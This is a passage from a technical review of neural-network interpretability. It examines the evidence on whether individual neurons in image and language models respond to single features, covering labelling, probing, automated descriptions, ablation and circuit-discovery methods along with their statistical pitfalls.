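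In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual high-level units with random combinations of units by looking at the images that produced the highest values for each. They found no distinction between the two, and suggested that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues reached the opposite result in *Network Dissection* (2017). They applied a random rotation Q to the activations f(x) of the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained to recognise places. If the rest of the network, g, receives Qᵀr instead of the rotated activations r = Qf(x), the network's answers stay the same, because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. But the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80 per cent after the rotation.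 *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of this work, adds that for most concepts the best single neuron matched better than the best of the rotated directions.

The disagreement probably comes from how they measured interpretability. Suppose three neurons respond to wheels, windows and clock faces, each with an activation of 10, and every picture contains only one of these. A random direction might give the neurons weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33. Pictures of wheels have a value of 8 along it, windows 5 and clock faces 3.3. The top pictures all show wheels, so the direction looks as interpretable as the wheel neuron, although it responds to three things. With hundreds of neurons, the largest weights are closer together and this effect is weaker, but looking at top images is still a lenient test. Counting distinct concepts is stricter, because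 ten directions that all match "wheel" count only once.

The result may also depend on which layer is measured. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that neurons in an image classifier's hidden fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones, tended to respond to a variety of concepts. An image generated to activate one of these neurons was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

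If rotation made no difference, that would count against labelling neurons at all. The 80 per cent fall shows that the neurons' coordinates are special, as we would expect of a privileged basis, but it doesn't show that each neuron responds to only one feature. A neuron that responds to both wheels and clock faces could still match "wheel" and add one to the count. The test also covers only the concepts on its list and only the top 0.5 per cent of each unit's activations.

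### The whole range of activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect we miss if we look only at the images that activate it most strongly. They switched off each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The top 0.2 per cent of images by activation accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect. One popular labelling method looks only at the top hundred images, which here is the same 0.2 per cent. The top 2 per cent of images accounted for 10 per cent of the effect, and the top 10 per cent for 31 per cent.

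A neuron's weaker activations can respond to a different subject than its stronger ones. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Sled dogs may be the link, since sleds are among the concepts that describe its strongest responses, but "snow" would still be the wrong label for most of the dogs. Another neuron responded to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, which is much closer to a single feature.

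Oikarinen and Weng described a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. They fitted the weights on 70 per cent of the images and tested the result on a separate 20 per cent. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best of three methods that give one label. The extra concepts explain only part of the improvement, because the one-label methods were designed to explain only the top activations. A correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86 per cent of the variation unexplained. Some of this may come from further features, and some from mistakes by the model used to identify the concepts in each image.

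La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and found the best description of each range as a logical formula with three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky". One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31 per cent when they considered only the highest activations.

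The increase from 31 to 85 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because five ranges give a neuron five chances to receive an unrelated label. If each range had an independent 31 per cent chance, 84 per cent of neurons would receive at least one. The lowest range is also hard to interpret, because 93 per cent of neurons received labels there made of colours or very general concepts. Untrained networks received the same kind of label, so the method produces such labels when activations are random. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgements subjective and treat the percentages as a rough indication.

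### Sparse probes

Another method starts from a feature and looks for its neurons. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict whether an input has some feature from a layer's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If the feature has its own neuron, a probe with k = 1 should do about as well as one with k = 10 or 100. A large improvement as k grows counts against the strict one-to-one form of the assumption, because it means no single neuron carries all the layer's information about that feature.

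Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features were represented by combinations of neurons. In middle layers, some features of the wider context seemed to have dedicated neurons. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though not for every feature.

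A probe's accuracy doesn't directly show how many features a neuron has. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are in French, and a neuron activates on all of them and on 100 English recipes. A probe using only this neuron identifies all 200 passages as French and is wrong about half of them. Adding a second neuron that responds only to the recipes lets the probe subtract them, and its predictions become perfect. The probe improves from k = 1 to k = 2 because the first neuron has two features, but the improvement might suggest that French is distributed over two neurons. If the dataset had contained no recipes, a probe using only the first neuron would have made no errors. A probe would also do better with two noisy copies of a French neuron than with one, though each copy has only one feature.

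A probe may also pick up a property that the network represents but never uses, which observation alone cannot rule out.

### Predicting activations from a description

A good label should let someone predict a neuron's activations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this test. They showed GPT-4 a few excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked it to describe what the excerpts had in common. GPT-4 then received only the description and new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

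Even a high score leaves room for a second feature. Suppose a neuron activates equally for two unrelated things, each present in 1 per cent of inputs, and the description names just one. If p is the frequency of each, the correlation on randomly chosen inputs is

√((1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))),

which is about 0.70 for p = 0.01. More generally, if the description covers a share s of the inputs that activate the neuron, and those inputs are rare, the correlation is about √s. A score of 0.8 is therefore possible for a description that misses 36 per cent of them.

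Low scores are also ambiguous, because the description may be poor, the model that predicts activations from it may misread it, or the feature may be hard to put into words. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter standard, treating each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 had rated most highly had high error rates. These errors are evidence against the descriptions, but they are evidence against the one-feature assumption only if no better single description exists.

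### Several descriptions for one neuron

Later methods allow a neuron more than one description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm uses these lists to sort the excerpts into five groups. A language model then describes each group. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, with quantities as its feature, but PRISM also found indefinite articles among the texts that activated it. The two may be loosely related, since "a" can mean "one".

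To score a description of a neuron, Kopf and colleagues asked a language model to write ten texts about the concept described. The score, called the AUC, is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen text does, so chance level is 0.5.

| Model | One description | Average of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
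| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The single descriptions for GPT-2 XL come from the method of Bills and colleagues, and those for Llama come from a different method. The last column compares the best of five attempts, chosen after scoring, with a single attempt, so some of the large gain it suggests would usually appear even for a neuron with one feature. When Kopf and colleagues sorted the excerpts into more groups, the best score rose and the average fell. The best score may have risen because finer groups isolate real features, but picking the best of a longer list would also raise it.

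The AUC can identify a bad description, but like the confirmation test that Dalal and colleagues used, it ignores whatever else activates the neuron. If a neuron responds equally to wheels and clock faces, the description "wheels" alone scores close to 1 even though it is incomplete.

PRISM's separate measure of polysemanticity is more relevant to the one-feature assumption. PRISM always returns five descriptions, so Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning. A low average similarity suggests that the neuron responds to several features. One neuron in GPT-2 XL scored 0.38, close to the 0.40 from human raters. Across the eight cases that seven people rated, the scores broadly agreed with the human judgements. But similarity is only a rough guide to whether two descriptions name the same feature, and the excerpts still come only from the top of the neuron's activation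 range.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. A language model writes broad explanations of a neuron, splits them into separate conditions and groups similar conditions. It then rewrites each group's description up to five times, guided by how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. The study found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers studied of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. These figures cover the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more things than a typical neuron.

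NeuronScope's rewriting step raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 over the same method without that step. Both versions allow a neuron several meanings, so this gain does not measure the benefit of allowing more than one. The comparison with a single-description method consists only of examples. In one example, an earlier method described a neuron as responding to the names of particular American university towns. NeuronScope gives that neuron three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town or city. Rolla is a town in Missouri, and towns known for an institution are a subset of all towns, so these may be one feature described at three levels of generality rather than three features. The number of meanings depends partly on how finely the language model splits its explanations.

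To measure what a second description adds, a study would have to compare a single prediction based on both descriptions with the best prediction based on one, using inputs that were not used to produce the descriptions. Neither PRISM nor NeuronScope reports this comparison.

### One word with two meanings

A neuron that activates for both a financial bank and the bank of a river looks polysemantic to anyone who sorts its inputs by meaning. It may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much this matters with 407 words that have at least two distinct senses. They compared the activity of MLP neurons on pairs of sentences, where the pair could share a word, a meaning, both or neither. They summarised the result as

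R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither),

where each M is the average similarity of the activations for one kind of pair. A positive R means that sharing a word makes the activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and sharing a word had the larger effect in all nine models they studied, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

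They then looked for form detectors, neurons that respond reliably to a particular word and less to others. For each detector, they divided the difference between its average activations for the word's two senses by the spread of its activations. In GPT-2, 67.3 per cent of the form detectors scored below 0.5, and Ait Hou and Hwa call these sense-blind. Only 0.1 per cent clearly separated the senses. The sense-blind share is high partly because of how the detectors were selected. A neuron had to respond consistently across all sentences with the word, and one that separated the senses would be less consistent. A neuron that activates on almost everything is also sense-blind, even though it doesn't detect any particular word.

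The 67.3 per cent is a share of form detectors, not of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the neurons it had flagged were no longer classified as polysemantic. They consider this a low estimate because they corrected for only the 50 strongest form detectors of each word. Most of the flagged neurons were still classified as polysemantic after the correction. A neuron that responds only to "bank" satisfies the one-feature assumption, as long as its label names the word rather than one of its meanings.

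### Which neurons, and in how large a model

Many of these results come from small or old models, and the results may change with model size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through two independently trained models and looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, whose activations correlated more strongly with each other than with those of any other neuron in the opposite model. They call these Rosetta Neurons.

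The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls to about 40 per cent of what it was. Untrained networks had hardly any matches.

Rosetta Neurons also became more selective in larger models, while other neurons did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vocabulary and measured how strongly the weights were concentrated on a small set of words. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether these reflected one coherent visual feature. The share of neurons judged to have one rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others.

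They explain this with a version of the superposition argument. In a larger network, more of the important features can have clean neurons, but the network also represents many more minor features, which have to share neurons. Different networks mix the minor features in different ways, so neurons that carry these mixtures rarely match a neuron in another network. In the mathematical version of the argument, the importance of the feature of rank r is proportional to r^(−β), and the number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

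The measurements of selectivity are weaker than the counts. A neuron's top twenty images are the same kind of narrow sample that hid the snow neuron's response to dogs. The language measure is based on what a neuron promotes rather than what activates it, so it could count a neuron like the one that pushes towards "John" as selective and miss a neuron that has one clear feature but mainly feeds later neurons. These weaknesses may partly explain why the results differ so much from those of Cammarata's preliminary audit, which found one main function for most neuron poles.

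Stronger evidence comes from one Rosetta Neuron for JavaScript in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages. The F1 score, which combines the share of the JavaScript that was picked with the share of the picks that were JavaScript, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that activated on JavaScript but had no match in the second model scored only 0.09, close to the 0.06 from random selection. This test is in effect a sparse probe with k = 1, and it covers more than the neuron's highest activations. But the collection contained only code, so we can't tell from this test whether the neuron also responds to something in ordinary prose.

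### A procedure for testing one neuron

The following steps combine the stronger parts of these tests.

1. Before looking at any activations, write down what will count as one feature and when two features count as related. Otherwise almost any set of inputs can receive a common label afterwards.
2. Record the neuron's activation on a large and varied sample of inputs. Set aside at least a fifth of them, and keep near-duplicates of the same text or image on the same side of the split.
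3. From the remaining inputs, choose examples at every level of activation, including zero, and write the best single description. For a language model, include the same word in different senses and different words with the same meaning.
4. Use the description to predict activations on the inputs set aside. Report the correlation for the whole sample and the errors at each level of activation, because a good fit at the top can hide a poor one below.
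5. Look for a second property that explains the errors. Among inputs set aside that have the same value of the first feature, check whether the second property still changes the activation. If it does, and the two are unrelated by the rule from step 1, the one-feature assumption fails for this neuron.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several random directions in the same layer, after rescaling the neurons so that their activations have the same spread. Allow the same number of attempts at a description each time. If one description predicts the random directions as well as it predicts the neuron, its success is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit.

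## Testing by intervention what neurons do

The tests in the previous section record a neuron's activations and leave the network unchanged. They can show that a neuron responds to wheels, but not that the network uses it to recognise them. If all the weights from the neuron to later layers are zero, its activation affects nothing, even if its label is perfect. More often, the effect depends on the input. The car neuron in the first section's example needs at least two of window, wheel and body. In a picture with all three, the wheel neuron's activation is 1, and switching it off lowers the car neuron's sum from 1.5 to 0.5, so the rule still gives "car". In a picture with only a wheel and a window, the wheel neuron's activation is also 1, but switching it off lowers the sum from 0.5 to −0.5, and the rule no longer gives "car".

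A neuron may respond to something even if later layers don't use it as evidence of that thing. Wheels and roads tend to appear together, for example, so a neuron that later layers use as evidence of a road may also respond to wheels. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues included such interventions in their 2023 test of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, and found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

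### Replacing an activation

An experimenter who intervenes on neuron i replaces its activation h_i(x) with another value and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resampling uses h_i(x′), the neuron's activation on some other input x′.
- Patching also uses h_i(x′), but with an x′ that differs from x in a chosen respect, such as a singular subject instead of a plural one.

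Setting a neuron's activation to zero is the simplest ablation, but it can remove more than a feature. If the activation is always close to 2.5, it carries almost no information about the input, yet later layers may depend on it as they depend on a bias. Zero ablation then disrupts the output, while mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, barely changes it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a case like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect on the margin, the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. Zero ablation of these neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zero ablation of 12 random neurons barely changed it. Ablating the selected neurons also lowered the margin on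 new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin stayed the same. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. The model needed these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried anything about a particular capital, although most researchers would take the ablation results as good evidence that they help the model to identify capitals. The neurons may still carry something that all ten questions have in common, such as the two-option format.

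Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes on a real input. For example, a neuron that is usually at 0 and occasionally at 10 might have an average of 0.1. Resampling uses only values that the neuron does take, but the network may never produce those values in combination with the other neurons' activations.

### How much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for

A group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when someone ablates the group. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when someone ablates all the other neurons. Both are matters of degree. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow earlier work in measuring them with two scores. Let m be a number that measures the behaviour, averaged over the test inputs. Then for a circuit C,

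faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the value for the intact model, m(∅) the value with every candidate neuron ablated, m(C) the value with only the circuit left intact, and m(M∖C) the value with only the circuit ablated. If these are 5, 1, 4.6 and 1.8, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score is better, since it measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

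Both scores are needed. If two neurons do the same job and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron takes over when the first is removed. A search that stops once it finds a faithful circuit would miss the second neuron. Errors can also cancel, because m is an average. A circuit that overshoots on half of the inputs and undershoots by the same amount on the rest has a faithfulness of 1.

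Other researchers use probabilities for m. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the intact model's probability for an output with its probability after zeroing the neurons either outside or inside a circuit. One of its circuits predicts the word "eat" in a story about a hungry character who goes looking for something. Setting a neuron for hunger to −5 times its activation sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin". Unlike ablation, this also tests the direction of the neuron's effect on the output. But the neuron may never reach such a value on real text, so the result is better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does.

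### A small circuit for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, needs to match a verb to its subject. They used pairs of sentences, one with a plural subject ("The parents", which takes "are") and one with a singular subject ("The parent", which takes "is"). In harder sentences, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 others to test the choice. Their m was the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

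The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all, so nobody can test every group. Researchers instead estimate each neuron's effect and keep the neurons with the highest estimates. The simplest estimate is

(h_i(x) − h_i(x′)) · ∂m/∂h_i,

where x′ is the other sentence of the pair. The first factor is how much the neuron's activation differs between the two sentences, and the second is how much m changes when the activation changes slightly. This is accurate only if the effect is proportional to the change, and the network's nonlinear steps often prevent that. A standard remedy, integrated gradients, moves the activation in small steps from one value to the other and averages the derivative along the way. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each of which needs its own backward pass through the network.

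Arora and colleagues then tried RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats every nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, the factor that applies on the present input. The nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies a number u by σ(u), which lies between 0 and 1. For u = 2, σ(u) is 0.881 and the result is 1.762. The ordinary derivative there is 1.091, and multiplying it by u gives 2.18, which overstates the contribution. RelP holds σ(u) at 0.881 and uses that as the derivative, so multiplying by u gives exactly 1.762. Where the network multiplies two activations together, RelP halves the derivative for each, so that it doesn't count their product twice. As a result, the scores in every layer add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the chosen circuits on the original model with mean ablation.

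Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, the numbers that a block adds to the residual stream, even though each block has fewer outputs (4,096) than neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the neurons' privileged basis. A neuron's contribution to the stream spreads over many output coordinates, so a circuit that needs one neuron may need a large share of the outputs. This weakens some of the earlier evidence against neurons, because previous comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used MLP outputs in place of neurons.

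With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats the same neuron at two word positions as two units, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. It also covers only the MLP blocks, while the attention blocks, which have to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb, kept working. The advantage of neurons over outputs also held when Arora and colleagues chose the neurons from single sentences instead of pairs.

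To find how the neurons are connected, Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the others, which gave up to 500,000 candidate connections per sentence. A circuit with about a tenth of these connections was still more than 80 per cent faithful.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a question that takes two steps to answer, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, 257 neurons had a high attribution score for the answer. They picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen for that group. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's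 top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states.

The automatic description of one neuron in layer 23 was the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron therefore helps the model get from a state to its capital for many states.

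The group names fit the neurons less well. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un". Both neurons may do what their group names suggest on this question, but the names would be wrong as descriptions of what they do in general. The selection of neurons also made the result look simpler, since the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons.

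### Searching for groups without choosing a task

In these experiments the researchers chose the behaviour first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from the neurons instead. Most of them work at Goodfire, like Cammarata. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each neuron at the last position of the prompt by

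|h_i · ∂ log p(w)/∂h_i|,

where w is the word or word fragment that the model thinks most likely to come next. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting graph into tightly connected groups of at most 128.

Shilov and colleagues checked whether their score could find neurons that other researchers had already identified. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the wild*, had found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that carry out addition in base ten. The model reuses them for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The 40 neurons with the highest scores included 17 of the 28 for plain sums and 14 of the 15 that apply to weekdays.

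These 28 neurons also illustrate a distributed feature. They fall into groups whose responses to numbers repeat with different periods. A response that repeats every ten numbers cannot distinguish 3 from 13, and one that repeats every two can only distinguish odd from even. No single neuron of this kind can identify the sum, but several together can. Someone who looked only at calendar questions might have labelled one of them "months", which would be wrong for the same reason as the label "Dallas" above.

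Shilov and colleagues tested their groups on millions of new prompts. Let p be the intact model's probabilities for the next word, and let S be some or all of the layers that contain the group C. The three tests are

- necessity: D(p, p without C) ≥ 0.7
- sufficiency: D(p, p with only C) ≤ 0.2
- layer necessity: D(p, p without S) ≥ 0.7.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), which is zero when the probabilities p and q are identical. If the intact model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the intervention lowers the word's probability to about 50 per cent, and 0.2 means about 82 per cent. All the ablations set MLP neurons to zero at the last position, and only in the layers S. In the sufficiency and layer necessity tests, Shilov and colleagues left running a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts. The layer necessity test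 is needed because a prediction that survives the loss of all the MLP neurons in some layers will probably also survive the loss of most of them, whatever group is left. Passing the sufficiency test would then be little evidence that the group matters.

| Requirement | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer, up to 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers, up to 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers, up to 128 neurons | 3.3% |
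| At least 1 layer, up to 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 layers, up to 16 neurons | 2.5% |

The baseline used groups made by shuffling neurons between the real groups within each layer, which kept the size of every group and the frequency of every neuron. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real groups passed the test on 9.94 per cent of prompts and the shuffled groups on 2.91 per cent. The real groups did much better than chance, but chance passes are not negligible when thousands of groups and many combinations of layers are tried on every prompt.

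In the same run, Shilov and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone, without the derivative. The resulting groups passed on only 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly worse than the shuffled groups, so how strongly a neuron responded was a poor guide to whether the prediction depended on that neuron.

For 10.3 per cent of prompts, a small group accounts for what the MLP neurons of at least one layer contribute. This doesn't explain the whole prediction, because attention and all the other layers remain intact. The method also misses any group whose neurons work at earlier positions, so the other 90 per cent of prompts may have small groups too. A language model sorted the groups by function, and the largest class, at 42.3 per cent, completes common phrases such as "each other". Another 19.5 per cent raise or lower the probability of particular words. Without two neurons in layer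 29, for instance, the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" rises from 21 to 74 per cent. Groups that retrieve facts or compute something make up only 3.7 per cent.

### When losing one neuron makes no difference

Six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, together help the model to continue after the article "an" by favouring words that begin with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 75 per cent. Without the six neurons, the most probable word is "crucial".

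Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group of six neurons had passed its tests on them. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When they kept the six plus four of the generally important neurons, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. This is strong evidence that the six account for most of what these layers contribute after "an". Among more than 20,000 other prompts on which the group passed, 99.7 per cent ended in "an". This would be hard to explain if the six were always equally active, like the constant neurons in Yavuz's capital questions. That possibility arises because the tests use zero ablation.

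They also tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers still removed. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
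| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron, in layer 14, restores most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing only that neuron does almost no damage because the other five compensate. An experimenter who switched off the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

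This redundancy doesn't contradict the strict one-to-one form of the one-feature assumption, which only rules out two neurons for the same feature within a layer, because the six "an" neurons are in six different layers. But it makes single ablations a misleading test of what a neuron does, because later layers can get the same information from several sources. The "an" neuron at layer 14 is only one of them.

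Redundancy also affects how much we can conclude from removing a whole group of neurons. Yavuz examines an experiment from Cammarata's essay that uses a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", but after 18 neurons are removed it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" falls to 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 91 per cent. The group matters, but the result doesn't show whether the model needs all 18 or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

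Yavuz tested this with similar questions in three models of about one to two billion parameters. For example, a model has to identify the hero as Simba before it can answer that the villain is Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, such as who the hero is. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, but never did so with 12 random neurons. Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each switched the answer.

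These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. How much information about "Simba" the neurons carry is also unclear. Patching in their activations from a question on an unrelated subject lowered the margin by roughly 85 to 92 per cent, nearly enough to switch a typical answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

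### Removing most activations at once

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs for text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks (experts) and uses only a few of them on each word. On every pass through the model, they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

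But different neurons matter for different texts, so this result doesn't imply that each neuron has only one feature. A neuron that responds to both wheels and clock faces would be among the strongest whenever either appeared. We would also expect this result under superposition, which depends on sparse activity.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in different contexts and which later ones use its activation, then grouped the contexts by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal importance than the rest. Having one dominant mode is a stricter standard than fitting a label based on inputs alone, because two contexts count as alike only if the network treats the neuron similarly in both. It is also more lenient than the one-feature assumption, which doesn't allow even a minor second mode. Tigges and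 colleagues claim only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can cover, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

They also tested descriptions of neurons by intervention. A language model predicted a neuron's activation on each word from the description alone, and they replaced the real activation with the prediction. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by ablation. The test improves on a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the network. Their 95 per cent accuracy at predicting whether a neuron activates on a passage is less impressive, because the comparison was with random text, most of which is unrelated to the description.

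According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range. Oikarinen and Weng had found that weaker activations accounted for most of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50. Language models of this kind may depend more on strong activations than older image classifiers do, but the two teams also measured the effect differently.

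The small share of neurons needed may also be specific to this model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent extra loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep on each word fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Reading every neuron behind a prediction therefore means reading many more neurons in a large model.

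Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. They also report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers what a neuron adds to the output, not what activates it, so their "John" neuron passes this test.

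### What a small circuit leaves open

A small circuit does not show that its neurons are specialised. If 10,000 behaviours each used 200 of Llama's 458,752 neurons, every circuit would be tiny, yet the average neuron would take part in more than four behaviours. A search that uses only sentences about verb agreement cannot detect its neurons' roles in other behaviours.

If a neuron has only one feature, any two inputs with the same value of that feature give it the same activation, so resampling the neuron between them should change nothing. The experiment has four steps:

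1. Draw a wide sample of ordinary inputs, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour.
2. For each input x, replace the neuron's activation with its activation on another input that has the same value of the feature, and record how much the output changes.
3. Repeat this with replacements from inputs chosen at random.
4. Divide the average change in step 2 by the average change in step 3.

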